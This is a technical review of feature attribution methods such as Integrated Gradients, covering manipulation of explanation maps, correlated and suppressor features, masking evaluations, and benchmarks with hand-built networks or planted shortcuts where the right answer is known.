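Anders and colleagues proved that, for data on a curved manifold, one can replace a classifier with another that agrees with it on all the data but has almost any chosen gradient map. This is possible because the data fix the gradient only in directions along the manifold. If the manifold has d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the mean squared error from the chosen map is at most d/D, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The theorem covers the gradient and two related methods. For Integrated Gradients, the evidence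 is the linear case and experiments in which Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. Retraining to alter Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three datasets.

To counter this attack, Anders and colleagues project each gradient onto the directions in which the data vary, which removes the part that an attacker can freely change. With Integrated Gradients, the original and altered models are guaranteed to get the same scores only if the baseline and every intermediate point also lie on the data manifold. Since this is hard to ensure, they use the projection computed at the input for the whole path, and report that it makes the maps more robust. For x₁ and x₂, projection gives both models scores of (½, ½). This prevents an attacker from exploiting the difference between the models, but it also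 hides which feature each model uses.

Attackers can also manipulate an attribution map by altering the image instead of the model. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made barely visible changes to photographs that kept the network's output almost constant but moved the attribution map close to a chosen target. They gave one photograph of a dog the map of a cat. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, and every image kept its label.

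Their explanation concerns the surface formed by inputs that share the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. They proved that this change is at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. Replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones lowers the bound, and in their experiments it largely restored the original maps. But the resulting scores describe the smoothed network, which may respond to inputs differently from the one in use.

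### Rankings across retrained models

Correlated features also cause trouble without an attacker, because retraining can shift a model's reliance from one to the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that under such conditions no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

- It matches the attributions of each model it describes.
- It stays the same when the model is retrained.
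- It ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof is that if one good model ranks x₁ above x₂ and another ranks x₂ above x₁, a ranking that matches both models must change from one model to the other. The preprint calls the last property "completeness", but it is unrelated to whether attributions sum to the change in output.

In a study centred on SHAP, Caraker and colleagues report unstable feature rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models and accepting ties. If a group of models is split evenly between f = x₁ and g = x₂, the average is (½, ½), which describes the group as a whole but no single model in it. For a user who wants to know what one deployed model relies on, a ranking that changes after retraining may still be accurate, because retraining produces a different model. Caraker and colleagues checked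 their deductions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this doesn't establish that their assumptions about training hold in practice.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The preprint misdescribes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey similarly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

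### Features that cancel noise

A model can also rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two measurements. The label z is either −1 or 1. The first measurement is x₁ = z + η, where η is noise, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly, although x₂ by itself carries no information about it. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

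If z = 1 and η = 3, the input is (4, 3). With baseline (0, 0), every path gives x₁ a score of 4 and the suppressor x₂ a score of −3. The suppressor's score is three times the size of the output, and it is correct by the causal definition, because resetting x₂ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 4. It would be a mistake to conclude from this score that x₂ is evidence about the label.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly reject the model or wrongly conclude that age affects the risk. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also score highly because it helps the model remove irrelevant variation. Attributions alone cannot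 show whether the model uses the watermark this way or as a shortcut to the label.

Haufe and colleagues also distinguish, in effect, between changing a model's input and changing the world. If the noise η changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the model's output, x₁ − x₂, stays the same. If someone edits only x₂, the output changes. Path attributions describe the effects of editing inputs, while scientists and doctors usually care about the effects of changes in the world.

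One proposed requirement is that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the label, and Integrated Gradients is among the methods reported to violate it. This requirement is too strict for some models. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that variables can be informative together even when neither is informative alone. Suppose two fair coins determine a label that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, so both would have to score zero, even though together they determine it. These scores would also violate completeness. If the baseline is two tails and the input is one head and one tail, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the scores should sum to 1.

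It is unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many attribution methods assigned importance to suppressors in simulations, but reported that the effect is hard to estimate for real applications and may vary between fields.

### What axioms and a well-defined task can restore

One defence of Integrated Gradients is that it is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, as in Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorem about monotone paths. Sarpong and Commey see axioms as a way to settle disagreements between methods, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

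These results help researchers choose among attribution methods, but they don't remove the limit set by the impossibility theorem. Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem applies to it no matter which other axioms it satisfies. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that axioms such as sensitivity are useful sanity checks but don't define what makes an explanation correct.

Both Haufe and colleagues and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Once users have specified which features to change, and by how much, they can make the change and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough such tests reliably detect a spurious feature if the model's output can change only so fast as its input changes, and that limit is known. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations detect, without false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases in which shifting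 ten pixels by up to 5 per cent changes the output by at least 1 per cent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels varied together.

If the model has no interactions between features, each feature's path attribution score exactly equals the change in output from resetting that feature to its baseline value. If features interact, the score and the change can differ, as they did for the product x₁x₂.

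For large inputs, path attributions are faster to compute than the effect of resetting each feature separately. Resetting the 150,528 intensities of a colour photograph one at a time takes 150,528 evaluations of the network, while Integrated Gradients scores all of them with at most a few hundred gradients. A user can therefore treat the scores as a shortlist of features to test directly. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that the shortlist contains the right features, so the shortlist's usefulness depends on how well the scores predict the effects of interventions in trained networks.

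## Masking tests

Researchers most often judge attributions by masking. They rank an input's features by attribution score, replace the highest-ranked ones with an uninformative value such as black, and record how far the model's output falls. Because masking changes the input, it gives more direct evidence than an axiom does about which features the model causally relies on. Most of the experimental evidence for least-resistance paths comes from such tests.

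### Four scores from one image

Consider an image with four patches, A to D, and a classifier that gives the label "cat" a log-odds of

z = −3 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a is 1 if patch A is visible and 0 if it is masked, and likewise for b and c. Patch D has no effect. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so the full image has a log-odds of 3 and a probability of 0.95. If an attribution map ranks the patches in the order A, B, C, D, masking them one by one gives these values:

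| Masked patches | Log-odds | Probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A, B | −2 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| A, B, C | −3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| All | −3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

The deletion score is the area under the probability curve as the masked share of the image rises from 0 to 1. It is 0.29 here, compared with 0.71 for the reverse ranking. Lower is better, because a good map ranks the evidence near the top. Insertion starts from the fully masked image and reveals the patches in order of rank, and the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95. The area under that curve is 0.71, and higher is better.

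Comprehensiveness, shown in the last column, is the drop in probability after masking. The log-odds score is the log-odds after masking, and more negative values are better. Salek and Enguehard convert it into the area between the log-odds curve and zero, so that higher is better for both measures. The two measures are closely related, although Salek and Enguehard treat agreement between them as converging evidence for their method. Both use the same masked images, and the log-odds rises whenever the probability rises, so for one image at one level of masking, the same map always scores better on both. The measures can differ only after averaging over images or masking levels, because the log-odds gives more weight to changes in probability near 0 and 1.

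All four scores depend only on the order of the features. A map that scores the patches (3, 2, 1, 0) and one that scores them (100, 2, 1, 0) get identical results, although only the first gives the right effects on the log-odds.

### What a masked image can show

Few of the photographs used to train image classifiers have a third of their pixels blacked out. If a classifier's output drops when an image is masked this way, the cause may be the missing evidence or the image's difference from the training data. A masking test therefore assumes that the model's response to masked images shows how it processes unmasked ones. Black pixels scattered over a bright object also create sharp edges, which can themselves change the output.

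The colour that replaces masked pixels determines what the test can detect. With a black fill, masking a black pixel changes nothing, so ranking black pixels highly does not improve a map's score. Salek and Enguehard do not state which colour they used. If it was black, their masking scores cannot confirm that highlighting the black jets in the photograph was right, and the zeros that Integrated Gradients gives to black pixels are correct for that test.

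Their test also ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, which can penalise a correct map. Suppose that patch D counts against the label, so that

z = −1 + 3a + 2b + c − 4d

The full image then has a probability of 0.73. A correct map scores the patches (3, 2, 1, −4), so the test masks D first, and the probability rises to 0.99. A map that wrongly gives D a score of zero masks A first, and the probability falls to 0.12. The wrong map therefore gets the better comprehensiveness score. Methods that rarely produce negative scores have an advantage in this test, and the least-resistance method's stated aim is to avoid scores that cancel.

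Redundant evidence causes a further problem. Suppose that the output is 1 if either A or B is visible and 0 otherwise. The rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, D, B both have an insertion score of 0.88, because revealing A is enough. Their deletion scores are 0.38 and 0.88 respectively, because the output falls only once both A and B are gone. To do well on insertion, a map only needs to rank one sufficient piece of evidence highly, but to do well on deletion it must rank every copy highly. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other even if both scores are measured correctly.

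### Repairs

One response is to retrain the model. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues describe RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new network on the altered images. Unfamiliar inputs can then no longer cause a drop in accuracy. Yang and colleagues object that retraining replaces the original network, which the attribution was meant to explain.

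This objection matters when features are correlated. For example, x₂ might always equal x₁ in the data for the earlier model f = x₁. If an experimenter removes x₁ everywhere and retrains, the new model can use x₂ without losing accuracy. The test would then count x₁ as unimportant, although it is the only feature the original model uses. ROAR measures whether the data still contain enough information without a feature, not whether a given model relies on that feature.

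A gentler repair is to change the fill. Yang and colleagues use the mean instead of black, which softens the artificial edges. They also combine insertion and deletion in a score called DiffID. For a masked share δ, it compares two images with equally many masked pixels:

DiffID(δ) = f(image without its lowest-ranked share δ) − f(image without its highest-ranked share δ)

In the first four-patch example, masking half the image leaves A and B in one picture and C and D in the other, so the score is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The paper says that both pictures lose their lowest-ranked pixels, but this must be a mistake, because the pictures would then be identical and the score would always be zero.

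If masking lowers the output equally in both pictures, that effect cancels, but the effect may not be equal. One picture may show an intact object on a plain background, while the other shows a background with a hole in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar inputs still affect the score.

Insertion and deletion tests can disagree, so relying on either alone is risky. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-34, Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of 0.489, well above the 0.355 for a random ranking, but its deletion score of 0.425 was worse than the random ranking's 0.356. Redundant evidence could produce this disagreement, but so could a copying error, since the table gives the same 0.425 as the insertion score for Integrated Gradients on another network. The plain gradient had the best deletion score on ResNet-34, 0.175, although the paper says that its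 own method consistently outperformed the others.

A more radical repair is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this part of the definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as masking a word, and require two things:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance.
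- Validity: the model has trained on the altered inputs, or its training has explicitly prepared it for them.

The language model Steerling-8B learns by restoring masked text. The masking rate varies during training from none of the text to all of it, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. Masking fails the validity condition for a classifier trained only on intact photographs, so even an excellent deletion score would not show that an explanation is faithful.

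The agreement condition is also stricter than a masking score because it concerns the size of each effect. In the earlier product example, each variable's score of ½ is half the effect of masking it, even though the ranking is correct. Completeness guarantees agreement only when every feature is reset to its baseline at once.

Madsen and colleagues developed Steerling-8B, and their definition suits it. Their argument for validity doesn't depend on that model, but it makes the faithfulness of an attribution depend on how the model was trained. Most image classifiers already in use would therefore need further training before masking could test their explanations, and that training might change what the classifiers rely on.

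### The Pascal VOC results

Salek and Enguehard tested the variational version of Geodesic Integrated Gradients on 100 random photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of labelled images. The classifier was a pretrained ConvNeXt with a final layer that they trained on this collection. They masked between 1 and 65 per cent of the pixels and computed the area under each curve. Higher is better in both columns:

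| Method | Comprehensiveness | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.21 | 1.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.19 | 1.16 |
| GradientShap | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by the derivative at the input and uses no path. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures the change in output. GradientShap averages gradients at points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for many partly masked inputs.

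The least-resistance method came first on both measures. Its comprehensiveness was 29 per cent higher than that of Integrated Gradients. Its gain in log-odds was 15 per cent over Integrated Gradients and 12.5 per cent over Input × Gradient, the next best method. The paper wrongly gives the 15 per cent figure as the gain over the next best method.

A random ranking reached a comprehensiveness of 0.16, so hiding arbitrary pixels produced more than half of the highest score. Subtracting this random score leaves 0.11 for the least-resistance method and 0.05 for Integrated Gradients, which makes the least-resistance method's advantage look larger. But simple subtraction isn't justified, because random pixels are scattered over the whole picture and may disturb the classifier more than a compact mask of the same size.

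Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals, citing limited computing power, and argue that the differences are large enough to be statistically meaningful with 100 images. But that also depends on how much the differences vary between images. If the difference in comprehensiveness between the two methods had a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, the 95 per cent interval around the average difference of 0.06 would run from about 0 to 0.12. They could calculate such an interval without new path searches, because the 100 results for each method already exist. Repeating the search with different random seeds would take a lot of computation, but it would address a separate source of variation.

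The experiment also covers only one network and one set of photographs. Salek and Enguehard list this as a limitation and recommend further tests, including insertion, deletion and ROAR. They also suggest using comprehensiveness or log-odds to tune the method's settings. Those scores would then measure how well the tuning had worked, so a fair comparison would need new images and preferably a different test.

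### The half-moons results and what purity measures

For the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard use their own measure, purity. They add up the absolute scores of each point's two coordinates, |A₁| + |A₂|, and rank the points by this total. Purity is the share of points in the top half that the network assigns to the upper crescent. They reason that the baseline has a score near zero, so the points that the network places in the upper crescent should receive the most attribution.

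The test used networks trained on data with noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65 and was repeated with five random seeds. Each method's score was the area under its curve of purity against noise. Perfect purity at every noise level would score 0.6, and a random ranking scored 0.299. The graph version of the least-resistance method scored 0.531, occlusion 0.520, the variational version 0.504 and Integrated Gradients 0.487. Dividing by 0.6, the width of the noise range, gives an average purity of 0.89 for the graph version, 0.87 for occlusion and 0.81 for Integrated Gradients.

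But purity cannot detect a wrong division of credit between the two coordinates. If a method swapped A₁ and A₂ at every point, or gave the whole total to the horizontal coordinate, every total would stay the same, and so would the purity. A rule that assigns f(x) − f(x′) to the horizontal coordinate and nothing to the vertical one uses no gradients and doesn't show which coordinate the network uses. It still gets almost perfect purity if the network's output is near 1 in the upper crescent and near 0 in the lower one and at the baseline, because it then ranks the upper-crescent points highest.

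Purity penalises large scores that cancel, because they inflate the total for some points and move those points up the ranking. No-cancellation completeness rules out this inflation, so Purity rewards the property the method was designed to have.

The most informative comparison is with Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which searches the same kind of neighbour graph without penalising steepness. With 15 neighbours each, it scored 0.470 and the least-resistance version scored 0.531, so the penalty seems to reduce harmful cancellation on this dataset. Occlusion, which uses no path, came within 0.011 of the top score, which suggests that simple interventions can capture much of what purity measures.

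The methods also rank differently on purity and masking. Input × Gradient ranked second on the photographs by log-odds, but its purity on the half-moons was only 0.328, just above random. Saturation may explain the low purity, since the gradient is close to zero at most half-moon points.

### Another low-gradient path

Salek and Enguehard, who developed Geodesic Integrated Gradients, produced both sets of results. Myana and colleagues tested Guided Integrated Gradients, which also tries to avoid large gradients, but did not test the geodesic method. In their tables they abbreviate the guided method as GIG, which Salek and Enguehard use for the geodesic one.

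The comparison used random samples of ImageNet validation images, a black baseline and 200 steps per path. The table sets the guided path beside the straight line of Integrated Gradients. Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better:

| Network | Insertion, straight | Insertion, guided | Deletion, straight | Deletion, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
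| EfficientNet | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The guided path did worse on deletion for all six networks. On insertion, it did better for two and worse for four. Its largest gain was on MobileNetV4, where it doubled the insertion score. Better insertion with worse deletion is expected if the guided path's map ranks one sufficient piece of evidence first and its duplicates low, but the scores alone cannot confirm that explanation.

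Myana and colleagues also restored pixels to a blurred copy of each image and tracked the network's accuracy as the image regained information. The guided path again did worse than the straight line on all six networks. IDGI, which gives the most credit to features with large derivatives, had better insertion and deletion scores than Integrated Gradients on every network, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large gradients are mainly noise. However, masking may favour features the network is highly sensitive to, including on unrealistic inputs.

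These results do not refute the least-resistance method, because Guided Integrated Gradients uses a greedy rule that moves different pixels at different times, whereas the variational search shifts whole images away from the straight line. But the guided path also scored lower than the straight line in Salek and Enguehard's own experiments, narrowly on the photographs and by a wide margin on the half-moons, where it scored 0.361. Avoiding large gradients is therefore not enough to improve these scores.

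The cause of the gain on Pascal VOC remains unclear. Unlike the straight line, the variational path can give scores to black pixels, and it also passes through different images and gradients. A useful control would displace the straight line by the same distance in random directions. If that path scored equally well, the gain would come from leaving the straight line rather than from searching for low gradients.

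### Equal scores, different explanations

Even a reliable masking score may not distinguish two maps that lead a user to different conclusions. On ResNet101, Myana and colleagues' softmax method and IDGI had nearly equal scores for insertion (0.489 and 0.492) and deletion (0.327 and 0.321). Yet the overlap between the map and the labelled object was 0.162 for the softmax method and 0.021 for IDGI. Part of this gap may come from the size of the pixel scores, because the overlap test keeps pixels that score above a series of fixed thresholds, while insertion and deletion use only the pixels' order. A user would still see two very different heat maps.

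Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also found that maps can look different but get similar masking scores, in their case when they changed how networks were trained. Their masking score, ROAD, is higher when accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, gradient maps scored 0.22 for an ordinary network and 0.21 for one trained to resist adversarial examples. But the second network's maps were much more concentrated on a few pixels, with a Gini index of 0.74 against 0.54. The two networks may rely on different pixels, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of methods on one model. ROAD did distinguish between methods on the same network, with Integrated Gradients scoring higher than the plain gradient for all nine networks in the main comparison.

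*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) provides a clearer case. Afifi studied six versions of a neural network that plans delivery routes one customer at a time. He applied the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a reference input. In the deletion test, he altered the customer with the highest score and checked whether the network chose a different next stop.

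Masking based on the plain gradient changed between 46 and 52 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the network. Some of that effect does not come from what the network learned, because in copies with random weights the same test changed 27 per cent of decisions for the versions without a graph-based encoder and 12 to 14 per cent for the others. The choice of attribution method made little difference. Averaged over the six trained versions, the three methods' rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

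Afifi then added up the scores by type of constraint and found that the methods explained the same decisions differently. For the versions without a graph-based encoder, the plain gradient assigned about 60 per cent of the attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated Gradients gave the largest share, over 40 per cent, to delivery time windows. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to the state of the route so far.

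Afifi calls the methods equally faithful, but the deletion test cannot show whether they are equally faithful about which type of constraint matters. The test ranks and alters customers, and each customer has both a demand and a time window. Two methods can pick out the same customer, one for its demand and the other for its time window, and get the same score. To find out which explanation is right, one would have to change the demands and the time windows separately and see which change alters the route.

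## Tests in which the right answer is known

If nobody knows what a model relies on, masking scores cannot show which of two conflicting maps is right. Some researchers therefore design tests in which they know the answer in advance. They may plant a cue in the training data, such as a watermark that appears only on images of one class, and check whether the attributions highlight it. Or they may set a network's weights by hand, so that they know every step of its computation.

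A planted cue is the right answer only if the trained model uses it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that left the central objects blank would have been correct, but a benchmark based on the design of the data would have marked it wrong.

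Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar problem in a benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and treated the background as the right answer. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on those images was accurate when given the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

Experimenters can check directly whether a network relies on a cue by changing the cue while holding the rest of the input fixed, and then changing the rest while holding the cue fixed. This check is unnecessary for a hand-built network, but such a network may behave less like the trained networks that people want to explain.

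### Hand-built networks for molecules

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each look for one group of atoms, called a motif, and output 1 if a molecule contains it and 0 if not. They are graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each atom and update it using signals from the atoms bonded to it. The researchers tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif, and on others with it, and found no errors. B-XAIC, a 2025 benchmark, has 50,000 molecules and seven tasks but uses trained networks, so a strange explanation map might come from a shortcut in the model.

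The baseline sets all of an atom's features to zero, which guarantees an output of 0. The right answer is the set of atoms that belong to any copy of the motif. Matuszek and colleagues use the AUROC to measure agreement with this answer. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen atom outside the motif. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

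They tried two versions of each network's last step. One outputs the strength of the strongest match in the molecule. The other combines all matches into an output between 0 and 1. The table shows the average AUROC over the 14 motifs:

| Method | Strongest match | Combined matches |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
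| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

Shapley Value Sampling adds features in random orders and averages their effects. SubgraphX searches for an important group of connected atoms, and the last two methods learn which parts of the graph to keep. Integrated Gradients is the only path method in the comparison.

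The plain gradient drops to chance when the network combines matches, because the output is then saturated at 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. With combined matches, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. Most of its errors were on the fourth motif, where it failed on 173 of 1,137 molecules.

### How an irrelevant atom gets credit

The fourth motif is an ester group joined through two carbon atoms to a nitrogen atom that carries two ethyl groups (two-carbon chains). In one molecule that Matuszek and colleagues examined, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group, a single carbon outside the motif. Integrated Gradients gave this carbon a higher score than two of the atoms in the motif.

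The network handles nitrogen atoms with three and four carbon neighbours in separate circuits. A unit that detects a fourth carbon switches off the three-carbon circuit and feeds the four-carbon one. On the path of Integrated Gradients, every feature that equals 1 in the molecule equals α, which rises from 0 to 1. The signal from a neighbouring carbon is the product of three such features: the sender is a carbon, the receiver is a nitrogen, and the bond is single. Each signal is therefore α³. The unit adds up four of them and subtracts 3:

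c = ReLU(4α³ − 3)

At α = 1 this gives 1. With only three carbons it would give 0. If we raise the feature that marks the methyl group as carbon by a small amount ε, the unit's value becomes

c = ReLU(4α³ + εα² − 3)

The effect of that change then travels through the network as follows:

1. At α = 0.9, 4α³ is only 2.92, so c is 0 and a tiny ε has no effect.
2. At α = 0.98, c is 0.76, and an ε of 0.01 raises it by about 0.0096.
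3. This strengthens the four-carbon circuit at the nitrogen atom.
4. The stronger signal passes to the carbon next to the nitrogen, and from there to the next carbon in the chain, where the network checks that all parts of the motif are present.
5. The output rises slightly.

The later units have thresholds too, so the methyl group's gradient stays near zero until α is about 0.96. It then spikes, peaking near 0.98, and Integrated Gradients adds this spike to the methyl group's score.

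Whether the score is wrong depends on whether partly removing an atom counts as a relevant change. The output is 1 with or without the methyl group, so in that sense the model does not rely on it. But Matuszek and colleagues also found that the output falls to 0 when the methyl group is partly present and the rest of the molecule is intact. A weak signal from the fourth carbon switches off the three-carbon circuit but does not complete the four-carbon one. The network therefore responds to a fraction of an atom, but no real molecule contains one, and the benchmark's answer key covers only whole atoms.

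Integrated Gradients makes a clearer error on the fifth motif. In one of two molecules that it ranked wrongly, a carbon in a ring outside the motif scored higher than some motif atoms. Setting this carbon's features to any value between zero and full strength doesn't change the output if the rest of the molecule is intact. The carbon affects the output only near the end of the path, where the other atoms are also slightly below full strength.

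A different path could avoid the error for the methyl group. If the methyl group's features reach full strength while all other atoms are still at zero, the output stays at 0 and the group's score is 0. If its features change last, the output falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1, so the contributions cancel and the score is again 0. The methyl group gets a nonzero score only if it changes together with other atoms.

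### The same answers with different scores

Matuszek and colleagues used lessons from these failures to build a network to mislead Integrated Gradients. The twelfth motif is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom. The original network finds it in one layer, and Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The new version has six layers, four of which do nothing but pass on signals from atoms that have an active neighbour. Every bonded atom is active, so this condition makes no difference for real molecules, and the network made no errors on a random sample of a million molecules.

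On the path, however, the atoms are only partly active, and the strength of each neighbour affects the signal, so atoms outside the motif receive credit. The average AUROC fell only to 0.97, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell to 7.6 per cent. The two networks respond differently to scaled-down molecules, so this result does not violate implementation invariance.

Another network uses a more common design and detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. Here Integrated Gradients had an average AUROC of 0.708 and ranked none of 9,999 molecules perfectly. One reason is that the network represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as a masked atom. As in the black-pixel problem, replacing the oxygen's features with the baseline therefore changes nothing, although removing the atom and its bond would change the output. The method also missed the atom next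 to fluorine, which must be present even though its own features add nothing to the output.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. The benchmark can show that an error is possible and what causes it, but not how common the error is in trained networks, because the benchmark's own networks were deliberately built.

### A hand-built image classifier

Zhang and colleagues used the same approach for images. Their main network, which has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and converts the counts into class probabilities. Pixels of the winning colour raise its probability, pixels of the other target colours lower it, and background pixels have no effect, so the right answer includes the sign of each effect as well as its location.

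They scored each map on precision, which is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, which is how fully the map covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F₁ score, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a dark grey with intensity 20 in each channel. It failed with a black baseline, mostly because its precision was lower.

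The pass is little evidence that the straight line is a good path. If the baseline is the true background colour, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every background pixel, so those pixels all score zero. Precision is then perfect if the test ignores signs, and random numbers multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would do just as well. The result does show how much a good baseline helps, but real photographs usually have no known background colour to use.

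The colour detectors are also unusually abrupt. A detector for the colour (255, 127, 0) responds only if the three intensities differ from it by less than one unit in total. On the straight line from the grey background to that colour, its output is zero until the last 0.3 per cent. A trained classifier usually responds over a much longer stretch, so a path method's results on this network may not hold for trained classifiers.

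Researchers can also use the network to check masking tests, because the right answer is known. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by insertion score and by agreement with the known answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42, but it fell to 0.02 when they modified the network to respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may. When they ranked by deletion score instead, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Salek and Enguehard's masking results for the least-resistance method come from a trained network, where such effects are possible.

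### Planted image artefacts

Zhou and colleagues took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring the edges, dimming the centre or shifting the colours of a stripe. A classifier that ignores the alteration will be right only half the time on average, so one that scores above 95 per cent on enough new images must be using the alteration.

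A missing watermark is also evidence that an image is negative, so the right answer for images of both classes is the whole region where an alteration could appear. If a classifier relies on the alteration, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside this region.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 classifiers, and 70 per cent of them passed 95 per cent accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. The best was GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many images as baselines. It put 69 per cent of the attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average, where random scores would put about 40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues did not test Integrated Gradients with a single baseline.

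The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. GradientSHAP also assigned more attribution to watermarks in larger type, even though the classifiers used the small ones too. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for an unknown cue, because people need the most help with cues that are hard to see. The test also measures attribution in a region that the experimenters already know. A user who doesn't know the region would have to notice it on the map and recognise what it means, so a map could do well on the test and still fail to reveal the cue.

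Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their attribution method before using it to explain a real model. Developers would train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that the method finds it. This would catch some failures, but a method that finds one feature, such as a watermark, may still miss another, such as a blurred edge.

### Planted words

Text makes it easier to say exactly where a cue is. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial words to film reviews and online comments. They used three kinds of shortcut:

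- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Two words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They trained two kinds of classifier, BERT and an LSTM. BERT is a transformer, the design on which modern language models are based, although it is small and old by current standards. An LSTM is an older design that reads words in sequence. The altered training sets were 20 per cent larger than the originals. For the two-word shortcuts, the researchers also scattered single special words through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the words would not look unusual by themselves.

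They used two accuracy checks to verify that the altered models relied on the shortcut. On test sets where only the shortcut predicted the label, these models averaged 99.91 per cent accuracy for BERT and 99.95 per cent for the LSTM. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same test sets, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label, and the altered models must have used the shortcut.

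Bastings and colleagues scored each method by counting how many of the shortcut words it ranked at the top. For a two-word shortcut, both words should rank in the top two. With this score, there is no need to decide how to divide credit between words that matter only in combination but, like a masking score, it ignores the sizes of the attributions.

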